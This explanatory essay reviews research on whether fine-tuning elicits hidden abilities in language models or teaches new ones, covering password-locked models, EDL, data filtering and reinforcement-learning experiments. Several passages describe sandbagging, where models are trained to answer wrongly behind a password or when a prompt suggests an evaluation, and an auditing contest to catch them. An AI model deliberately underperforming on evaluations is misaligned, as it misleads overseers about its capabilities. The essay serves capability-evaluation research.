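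The small number of demonstrations is probably part of the explanation, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. But it can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on the ordinary locks rose to about 52% when Niyigaba and colleagues used the same number of demonstrations to adjust only selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The results of ordinary fine-tuning also varied widely from run to run. How well fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability therefore depends on the training method as well as the model, and a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

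### From recovery back to presence

Even if fine-tuning recovered every planted ability, it wouldn't follow that every ability seen after fine-tuning was there before, because training can also raise the scores of models that lacked the ability.

Suppose that latent and missing abilities are equally common, and that a short course of fine-tuning brings out 95% of the latent ones. If it also teaches 5% of the missing ones, an ability that appears after fine-tuning has a 95% chance of having been latent. If it teaches 50% of the missing ones, that chance falls to 66%. Password-locked models provide evidence only about how often fine-tuning brings out latent abilities. Estimating how often it teaches missing ones requires models known to lack the ability, like the control model in the story experiment.

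*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which of them were hiding abilities. Two of the five were password-locked versions of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test in question raised both models' scores to at least the level they reached with the password.

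But the same training also improved models with no lock. One gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, and so did an untouched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on part of a reasoning test. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly perfect scores, because the opponent always replied in the same way and the model could repeat the moves from the demonstration. Even with access to training, the searching team classified only two of the five models correctly.

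The password didn't reveal everything in a locked model called Oak either. Oak's lock affected only a set of computer-security puzzles, where the password raised its score by 13 points. Training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. At most 13 of those points can come from removing the lock. The other 22 or so may come from skills that the original model had but seldom used, or from something the demonstration taught. Part of the gain may also be luck, since Taylor and colleagues trained for many passes over the example and kept the version that scored best on the test.

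Improvement on other tasks doesn't reliably distinguish unlocking a hidden ability from teaching a new one. The other locked model, Cedar, hid its abilities broadly and improved across tasks, as might be expected from unlocking, but training Oak on other tasks left its hidden security skills locked. Newly taught skills might be expected to help only on the task taught, yet Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not locked, gained as much on the reasoning test from a programming demonstration as from a demonstration of the test itself.

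### How natural a planted ability is

Planted abilities may also be easier to recover than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their locked models had been trained specifically to do the task well whenever the password was present, so the good behaviour was recent, well practised and blocked only by a simple condition. A natural latent ability may not exist in such a ready-made form. The weak models in their experiments had also learned from the strong model's answers, which may have made reinforcement learning more effective than it would be elsewhere.

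Studies of other models with planted behaviours indirectly support this objection. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. They ran each model on unrelated web text, before and after fine-tuning, and compared its activations on the first few tokens. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding this difference to the model's activations made the model write text resembling the fine-tuning data.

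An AI agent that could inspect these differences identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only query the models, up to 50 times. Broad training for chat produced few or no such differences. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the narrow data greatly weakened them, but sometimes also weakened the behaviour the researchers were trying to plant. However, none of the 33 models was password-locked, and a behaviour that is easy to detect from inside a model may not be easy to bring out by training.

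Le and colleagues come closer to testing the objection. They used reinforcement learning to make models answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, and they varied the wording of the cue so the models couldn't rely on a fixed password. Their edit still recovered 95% to 101% of the hidden performance in three families of models. But the direction that restored abilities hidden behind a password differed from the one for models hiding abilities because of an instruction in the prompt, and using one in place of the other worked poorly or not at all. When they applied the reinforcement learning to freely written answers instead of a single choice, the edit failed to restore fluent, correct answers in three of four usable runs.

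## The amount of training needed as evidence

An ordinary model has no password that reveals what it can do, but researchers can measure how much training a behaviour takes to appear. If it appears after very little training, most of it was probably already in the model, because a little training can't teach a model much. A behaviour that takes a lot of training to appear was probably learned during that training.

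The amount of training can be measured by the number of parameters changed, the number of examples used, the computing power used or the information the model absorbs. These measures often give different results, which is one reason the criterion is harder to apply than it sounds.

### Training a hundred parameters

A language model has billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and fine-tuning can change all of them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested how few need to change for fine-tuning to work. The researchers trained only a randomly chosen set of parameters, then measured how far this closed the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

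Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pre-trained model's score and the fully fine-tuned model's, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If those scores were 30% and 70%, closing half the gap would mean scoring 50%. The pattern held across subjects, task formats, model sizes and model families, including models trained to reason at length.

A hundred parameters can store very little new knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters hold 200 bits, or about 25 characters of plain text. The estimate comes from whole models trained on collections of facts, so it may not apply to a few parameters in a finished model. But even if each parameter were a 32-bit number and every bit stored knowledge, 100 of them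 would hold only about 400 characters. So almost everything the model knows about medicine or law after such training must be stored in the parameters that didn't change.

The argument is weaker at the upper end of the range. Ten thousand parameters at 2 bits each could hold about 400 words, which is enough for a short procedure the model had never learned. Training a randomly chosen set of parameters is also a good general method of fine-tuning. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* found it competitive with LoRA, a popular method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, when both trained similar numbers of parameters. So success with this method doesn't by itself show that an ability was latent.

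An S-shaped (logistic) curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap they close. The curve rises smoothly, so it doesn't show where elicitation ends and teaching begins. The number of trained parameters also doesn't indicate how many examples the training used.

### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Donoway and colleagues measure information directly with a quantity they call excess description length (EDL). It uses the model's loss on each correct answer, or label. If the model gives the label a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the loss is 2 bits at a probability of 25% and zero at 100%.

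For each training example, they record the loss $\ell_i$ when the model first sees it, before it has trained on that example. They then subtract $L_{\text{test}}$, the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

They explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has the labels and sends them to Bob one at a time, using the model's predictions to shorten each message. After each label, both train their copies on it in the same way. The total length of her messages is the sum of the first-sight losses. They then subtract the part that even the finished model couldn't have predicted. The remainder is what the model absorbed and can use on new examples.

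Suppose a model trains on ten labels. Its losses are 2 bits on the first, 0.5 on the second and 0.2 on each of the other eight, and its final test loss is 0.2. The losses add up to 4.1 bits. Subtracting ten times the final test loss leaves 2.1 bits, which is the information the model absorbed. If the losses instead fall steadily, from 2.0 to 1.8 and so on down to 0.2, they add up to 11.0 bits, and the model absorbed 9.0. Both runs start and end at the same loss, but the model absorbed over four times as much information in the second.

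The table extends the two invented runs to show how EDL grows with the number of examples. The loss is assumed to stay at 0.2 after the tenth example, and the test loss at any point is assumed to equal the loss on the next example.

| Number of training examples | Bits absorbed per example, rapid fall | Bits absorbed per example, steady fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
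| 5 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

Donoway and colleagues expect that in practice, when training elicits an ability, the first examples have most of the effect and the amount absorbed per example falls from the start. When training teaches an ability, they expect the amount to rise at first, because the model needs many pieces before it can predict new cases well. In one of their toy models, a task consists of separate facts and each example reveals one at random. With 100 facts, the amount absorbed per example peaks at about 179 examples, when the model has seen about 83 of the facts.

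They report the same patterns in Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. When they shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as expected, because memorising random labels doesn't help with new examples. In the most convincing test, they first taught a model multiplication in operator notation. This cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper that also uses EDL, extends the evidence to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of the model's best performance.

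### When the bits mislead

Many tasks require a model to find the answer and give it in a particular format. A model may be able to name Paris as the capital of France but lose marks because the test requires the letter B. It usually learns the format within a few examples. Donoway and colleagues warn that this can produce an early drop in EDL per example even when the training is teaching a new ability, so researchers who stop an experiment too soon could mistake teaching for elicitation. They recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. The same problem may affect the parameter experiments, since training 100 parameters could have closed part of the gap by teaching the format.

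A single example can also be surprisingly informative. Suppose a learner considers eight rules equally likely, and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain input. If the label is "yes", it carries 3 bits of information and identifies the correct rule. Donoway and colleagues use this kind of case to explain how one demonstration can unlock an ability, as it often did in the password experiments. The model has several ways of responding, and the example determines which one it uses, which improves every later answer.

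The paper's claim that a label can share more information with the rule than the label's own entropy (its average information content) is mathematically false. In this example, a "no" would have provided only about 0.2 bits and left seven rules possible, so the average over both outcomes is about 0.54 bits. The paper's explanation of elicitation doesn't need this claim, because a few bits are enough to choose among a few rules.

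A few bits are also enough to teach something small. If four candidates stood in an election after the model's training text ended, and the model assigns them equal probabilities of winning, learning the winner takes 2 bits. Choosing among four abilities that the model already has can also take 2 bits. EDL measures how much information the model absorbed, so it does not distinguish between these cases. A low EDL is therefore good evidence of elicitation only if the ability that appears is much larger than anything the training could have taught.

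This measure can also fail to detect narrow abilities. If a model learns a rule that saves 1 bit but applies to only 1% of inputs, the average saving is 0.01 bits per example. A tester using a broad test set could therefore miss a dangerous skill, even if the training had taught it from scratch.

The result also depends on how the developer trains the model. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the same model could reach the same final loss more slowly, with higher losses along the way and therefore a higher EDL. In the example above, the model whose loss fell rapidly could have shown the steady fall instead if it had been trained with a lower learning rate. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise keeping the training method fixed in any comparison.

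EDL has so far been defined only for supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score carries at most 1 bit, and if one answer in 1,000 passes, it carries about 0.01 bits on average. The model may have to write a great many answers to receive very little information, so a training run that uses a lot of compute doesn't necessarily teach the model a lot.

### What missing knowledge costs

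Measuring how much training it takes to teach a model something requires a model that lacks some knowledge for a known reason. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, filtered to remove documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version used a small classifier to let some flagged documents back into the last 50 billion tokens.

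They then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 scientific documents about those subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models that were trained on the unfiltered text and given safeguards afterwards. Other researchers had typically undone safeguards of that kind within a few hundred steps.

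O'Brien and colleagues also ran the same fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, and the results distinguish hidden from missing knowledge better than the amount of training needed does. Some of the unfiltered models had a safeguard based on circuit-breaking, the technique behind the harder password locks. Training on Wikipedia quickly made that safeguard ineffective, but it didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subjects. General articles could supply little of that knowledge, so the circuit-broken models must already have had it.

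Scores can even rise when the training text is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the biology documents with false information, hoping to make the filtered models more resistant. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' test scores instead. They suspect the text made the models better at guessing answers from the wording of the questions, although they had already removed many questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

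The 305 million tokens are far more text than the single demonstration that often opened a password lock, but less than 0.06% of the models' pre-training text. The training took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues describe this much training as "not a very large amount", since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle. The documents they used came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

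In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, partly because a model can learn from short passages in otherwise unrelated text. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

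The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. These ratios show how much medical knowledge the models lacked, not how much fine-tuning they would need to regain it. Filtering was about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge after pre-training.

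Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further and train against the unwanted knowledge. They filter out medical documents that make up 20% of the text. After every 50 steps of ordinary pre-training, they take one step that lowers the probability the model gives to some of the removed documents. They then count how many tokens of medical papers each model must be trained on before its loss on such papers falls to that of an unfiltered model.

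| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then removal after pre-training | Document filtering with suppression (DETER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
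| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the amount of training needed by about 20. The more striking result is that about 100,000 tokens were enough after document filtering alone, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million. The two studies used different subjects and models of different sizes, but much of the difference probably comes from what they measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but answering specialist questions takes particular facts, which a short course of training may not contain.

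Glarou and Jaggi's results also show that needing more training to learn a subject doesn't always mean a model had less exposure to it. The suppressed models had processed medical documents that the filtered models had not, yet they took longer to learn medicine. Suppressing a subject may make a model's parameters a worse starting point for learning it later.

### What a high or low cost can establish

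The amount of training measured in an experiment is only an upper limit on what the behaviour requires, because someone may find a method that needs less. A small amount is therefore more informative than a large one. The parameter experiments also give upper limits, and fewer than 100 parameters might be enough if they were chosen better.

Needing many training examples can wrongly suggest that fine-tuning created a behaviour. It would have done so when Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to unlock multiple-choice performance. The number needed can also depend on the training method. Niyigaba and colleagues found that a method adjusting only selected parts of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model did better with four demonstrations than ordinary fine-tuning did with sixteen.

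The amount of training that developers choose to use is weaker evidence still, because the size of a dataset doesn't show how many of its examples were necessary. To find that out, one needs to know how performance rose as the dataset grew. People who think fine-tuning teaches skills point to datasets such as OpenMathInstruct 2, where performance kept improving with up to 14.3 million examples. But Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* gives about 1 million prompts as a rough industry norm for excellent instruction tuning.

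The starting model also matters. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse. The 29 solutions can't have contained a general ability to reason, because the smaller models should then have gained more from them. But larger models may also learn new things from fewer examples, so this difference doesn't prove that the whole ability was latent in the largest model.

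The criterion works best for facts. Even a very capable model cannot deduce the result of an unpublished experiment, so it needs some minimum amount of information from an outside source. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They could use the information when it was provided, so they mainly lacked the facts.

Skills have no clear minimum amount of training. The rule for long multiplication fits in a paragraph, but a model may need thousands of examples to learn it, or very few if it already knows how to multiply single digits and carry. If it needs very few, it is hard to say whether the training taught a new skill or completed one the model mostly had.

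The amount of training needed is even weaker evidence when the behaviour is a tendency. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another group had pre-trained on text filtered for toxicity were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered models. They suspect that toxicity, unlike a scientific fact, doesn't depend on precise knowledge from a small set of documents. If so, a model may become abusive after very little fine-tuning, even if its developers removed most of the abuse from its pre-training text.

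## How much earlier exposure is enough

The amount of training a behaviour needs is only indirect evidence about where it came from. Knowing everything in the model's earlier training text would be better, but nobody outside the developer has that information for most models. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Qwen, a family of models that many studies of reinforcement learning start from. Its developer has not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in the pre-training data. When a Qwen model solves something new after fine-tuning, a sceptic can always suggest that the solution was in that data.

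Some researchers train small models from scratch on text they control, so they can vary how much of a skill the pre-training contains, keep the later training the same, and see when the skill appears. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar for facts about biology, and others have done it for reasoning.

### Stories about zoos and schools

The most direct test is in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025). It uses a program that generates arithmetic problems by selecting quantities, setting how they depend on one another, and turning the result into a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. For example, if a zoo has 6 lions and 2 more elephants than lions, how many animals does it have? That takes two operations, and the hardest problems take 20. The same calculation can appear in any of the three settings.

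The models had 100 million parameters and were trained from scratch only on these stories, 10 billion tokens in total. Another program checked every written solution and accepted it only if each necessary step used the right quantities and got the right value, and the final answer was right. A model that only guessed "14" for the zoo problem would fail, so success within 128 tries is much better evidence of ability here than it usually is.

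In the exposure experiment, the models learned zoo stories of every length from 2 to 20 operations. School stories made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the pre-training data, and none of them needed more than two operations. All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning on about 205,000 problems of every length, half of them set in schools.

With 1% earlier exposure, the models learned to solve the school problems, even at 20 operations, and the gain in pass@128 was as much as 60 percentage points. With 0% or 0.1%, they did not learn to solve them, and rewards stayed flat during training, probably because the models produced too few correct solutions for training to reinforce.

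Zhang and colleagues also varied the later training and the kind of school stories in the pre-training data:

| School stories in pre-training | School stories in reinforcement learning | Result on school stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No transfer |
| 0.1%, two operations only | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 50% | Success up to 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations only | 0% or 1% | Very little transfer |
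| 1%, two operations only | 10% | Pass@128 rose by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, from 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial transfer |

Even in this experiment, 1% isn't a fixed minimum. A tenth as much exposure was enough when it included long problems, and the models then needed no school stories during reinforcement learning (last row). Exposure alone isn't always enough, though. Models that had seen only short school stories needed practice on school problems before they could solve long ones (fourth row).

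The failure at 0% may come from missing vocabulary, a simpler cause than missing reasoning. A correct solution has to name each quantity, such as the number of elementary schools in a city, and pre-training data without any school stories did not contain those words. An ordinary language model is pre-trained on nearly every common word, so it would rarely have this problem.

### Problems longer than any in pre-training

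In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the settings the same and varied the difficulty. They pre-trained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 tries, the model solved nearly all problems in that range and some with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained separate copies of the model with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths.

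On problems within the pre-training range, reinforcement learning improved the first-try success rate but never pass@128. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning only sharpened abilities the model already had. But pass@128 was already close to 100% on these problems, so it could hardly have risen even if the model had gained a new ability.

Beyond the range, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the model had almost never solved and which appeared in neither stage of training. Rewards stagnated and the model learned little when the training problems had 17 to 20 operations. Rewards also stagnated on problems of 7 to 10 operations, because the model could already solve them.

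This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the pre-trained model showed no trace of. Zhang and colleagues generated all of the pre-training data, so they know it contained no 15-step solutions. The model could already do every kind of step, so the gain was in combining them into longer chains.

The benefit also depended on how much of the harder material the pre-training data included. When 20% of the pre-training problems came from the top of the range, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on the longest problems by more than 22 points. With a larger share, the pre-trained model started out better and gained less.

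Exposure can also come late, during mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which the model continues to predict text, but on selected material. With the same total compute, combining mid-training on problems of 11 to 14 operations with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the longest problems. But with more compute, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128 on those problems. So more reinforcement learning can sometimes make up for less earlier exposure.

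### Habits that make training work

Researchers can also add to an ordinary model's earlier training, even if they don't know everything that training contained. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, a study using Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

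The pre-trained models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similarly low scores. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked (abandoned an approach that wasn't working and tried another). It also set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama, which rarely did any of these things. To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama some extra training before the reinforcement learning.

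| Llama's extra training | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| 1,000 Countdown solutions with the habits | As good as Qwen or better |
| Solutions with the same habits but wrong answers | Same as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text as long as the real solutions | 30–35% |
| 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the habits | About as good as Qwen |
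| 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

The condition with wrong answers is the most informative, because Llama could not have learned correct solutions from those examples, so the way of working must have helped. The placeholder condition shows that longer answers alone were not enough. The mathematical text shows that the habits did not have to come from Countdown. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets of text, with instructions to include the habits in one of them, so the comparison also controls for rewriting style.

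In this study, the demonstrations taught the habits and reinforcement learning turned them into a skill. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which backtracking models found new strategies during reinforcement learning, while models without backtracking had limited or mixed gains.

Whether Llama needed examples to learn the habits is less clear. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) presents three solutions in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checks its work, corrects itself or backtracks after reinforcement learning without demonstrations. That model was larger and had already been trained to follow instructions, so it may have picked up the habits before the reinforcement learning. Three solutions also don't show how common the habits became. A model may have some internal basis for a habit that sampling its answers cannot reveal.

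### Where "wait" comes from

Reasoning models often write "wait" before going back over a step. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found such reflection during pre-training, for example in a partly trained version of the open model OLMo-2, although some developers have described reflection as a product of reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also found self-checking in some pre-trained models, and reinforcement learning did not always make it much more common.

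In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word itself through the training of models with up to 32 billion parameters. In OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released the model at each stage of training, the word appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pre-training and 4.03 times after mid-training, which included examples of written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning on the finished base model then raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13.

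When the pre-trained model did not use the word "wait", reinforcement learning rarely introduced it. In 17 of 18 such runs, the word's frequency stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, although accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18. One 32-billion-parameter model improved from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy but wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens.

The exception started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which wrote "wait" once in about 434,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, it wrote the word 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times as often. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, but they can't check this because they don't know whether the model's pre-training included reasoning examples.

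Exposure also does not guarantee that a habit will survive. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait", and the model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it never wrote the word in three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41% to 78%.

These results track the word "wait", but a model can check its work without writing it. Counting the behaviour itself is harder. When Kou and colleagues used two language models to label revisions in 60 sentences, one model's labels showed a fall during training where human experts found a rise. Gandhi and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to count habits. Their main result is more reliable because it is based on Countdown scores.

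### Which style training amplifies

A pre-trained model often has several ways of answering the same question, and the mixture of its training text affects which one dominates. Zhao and colleagues trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical documents and three sets of worked solutions. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, each in a different format, while OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language. Because the formats are easy to recognise, the researchers could tell which set each answer resembled.

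Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems nearly always made one answer format dominant, usually within the first pass over the data. Sometimes this was a format that had initially been less common. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but ended up using almost only TinyGSM, which gave more correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pre-training mixture. The new model started with a similar split between the formats, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. This time, however, the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant during fine-tuning, and the final accuracy was lower. So two models whose samples looked similar before fine-tuning came to favour different formats.

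Model size also mattered. A billion-parameter model trained on all three sets shifted to ordinary language, even though that was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. A prediction based on each format's frequency and accuracy would have been wrong.

In all these cases, the format that became dominant came from the pre-training data, which supports the view that reinforcement learning amplifies what a model has already learned. But the models also improved on harder problems than those used in reinforcement learning. A model with one billion parameters went from 33.4% to 43.6% on a set of competition problems after reinforcement learning on school mathematics alone. Its pre-training data had included similar competition problems, so this gain may also have depended on earlier exposure.

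### Larger models and the 1% figure

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), the closest follow-up at a larger scale, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pre-trained a billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. They applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. For the copy saved after 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 2% to 18%. If the mathematics was spread evenly, that copy had seen roughly 800 million tokens of it.

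Chance also affects whether a weak ability grows. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed, and the 18% comes from runs that worked.

Reinforcement learning helped less on competition problems. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies, a model four times as large and another 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning. The larger model started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller one. The extra text produced a much larger gain. Models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, which would fit with training needing some successes to build on.

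As in the small experiments, relevant earlier exposure made reinforcement learning more effective. These results do not test the 1% threshold, because Bansal and colleagues varied the overall amount of mathematics rather than the share of one unfamiliar setting.

There may be no sharp threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried only four levels of exposure, so in their set-up the change could lie anywhere between 0.1% and 1%. They also used a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model of training, that fine-tuning converges exponentially faster the better a model has already learned the relevant skills. A small difference in exposure could therefore determine whether a model succeeds within a fixed amount of training, and a longer run might succeed with less exposure.

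One per cent is also a lot of text. If the percentages count tokens, 1% of 10 billion is 100 million tokens, as much text as several hundred novels, all of it very simple school stories. For a model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, 1% would be 100 billion. Nobody has shown whether the share or the absolute amount matters more, so we can't assume the 1% figure applies to large models.

The same number of tokens can also have different effects in different settings. About 10 million tokens of two-step school stories were too few for Zhang and colleagues' models, but 8.3 million tokens of suitable mathematical text were enough to change how Llama learned Countdown. Llama had already had broad pre-training, and it received the mathematical text in a single block just before reinforcement learning.

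The percentage of dangerous material left in pre-training data after filtering is therefore a poor measure of safety. In the zoo and school experiments, 0.1% was enough when it included the full range of problems, but not when it included only the simplest. A few detailed documents that slip through a filter could pose a greater risk than a larger number of elementary ones.

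## When the model has the parts but not the whole

Suppose training makes a model succeed at a task whose steps it could already do separately. One could call the ability latent because the model already had the steps, or new because no feasible number of samples before training would have contained a complete solution.

Suppose a model can compute 25 functions but has never applied one to the result of another. There are 625 ways to chain two of them and about 244 million ways to chain six. To solve any of these chains, the model only has to compute the innermost function and then apply each of the others in turn to the latest result. Learning this rule might take only a few bits of information, which looks like elicitation, even though going from solving none of the chains to solving many looks like teaching.

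Several groups have taught a model the component skills, withheld the combinations, and tested whether reinforcement learning can supply them, with conflicting results.

### Learning to chain functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names, so that a model couldn't guess what they did from the names. One of them, func_16, reduces any run of the same character to one. Another, func_15, puts « and » around every character. Starting from "aab", func_16 followed by func_15 gives «a»«b», but the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b».

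Yuan and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. They first had it work through single functions with the definitions in the prompt. They then fine-tuned it on its own correct answers with the definitions removed, so it had to learn what each function's name meant. This method is called rejection fine-tuning.

In the second stage, they trained copies of this model in different ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final string. The training chains used one group of functions and the test chains used the other, so remembering particular pairs wouldn't help.

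| Second stage of training | Accuracy on chains of two | Accuracy on chains of three |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on chains of two | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on chains of two | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on short chains also raised accuracy on chains of four from 1% to about 15%. On chains of five, the trained model beat the starting model by 4 percentage points with one try each and by about 25 with 1,024 tries each. Training therefore did more than make the model more reliable.

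The large gap between the two methods after training on chains of two may come from how they treat mistakes. In more than half of its answers to chains of three, the starting model ignored the chain and, for example, dealt with only one function. Reinforcement learning makes such answers less likely, while rejection fine-tuning only leaves them out of the training data. After reinforcement learning, the model never ignored the chain, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

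The skill also carried over to Countdown, the number game in Gandhi and colleagues' study. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on chains of string functions raised this to 35% without further Countdown training. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had learned to chain string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

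Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught a new skill. But their starting model already solved about 5% of chains of three, and many chains of two given enough tries. Nested function calls are also common in computer code, so Llama's pre-training data almost certainly included examples of the general idea. The experiment held back combinations of these particular functions, which is a weaker condition than the model never having combined anything.

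Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided the second problem by pre-training their own model on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps. After reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved, even when sampled far more times. The pre-trained model still solved them occasionally, so training had some successes to build on. Rejection fine-tuning again helped early and then levelled off.

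### Choosing between two strategies

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) are more pessimistic. Their problems use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where a result counts only as its remainder after division by 11, so 12 becomes 1. Arbitrary symbols replace the numbers, to make the model rely less on the arithmetic it learned in pre-training. In some problems the model must find the result of several operations on a given number, and in others it must work back from the result to the starting number.

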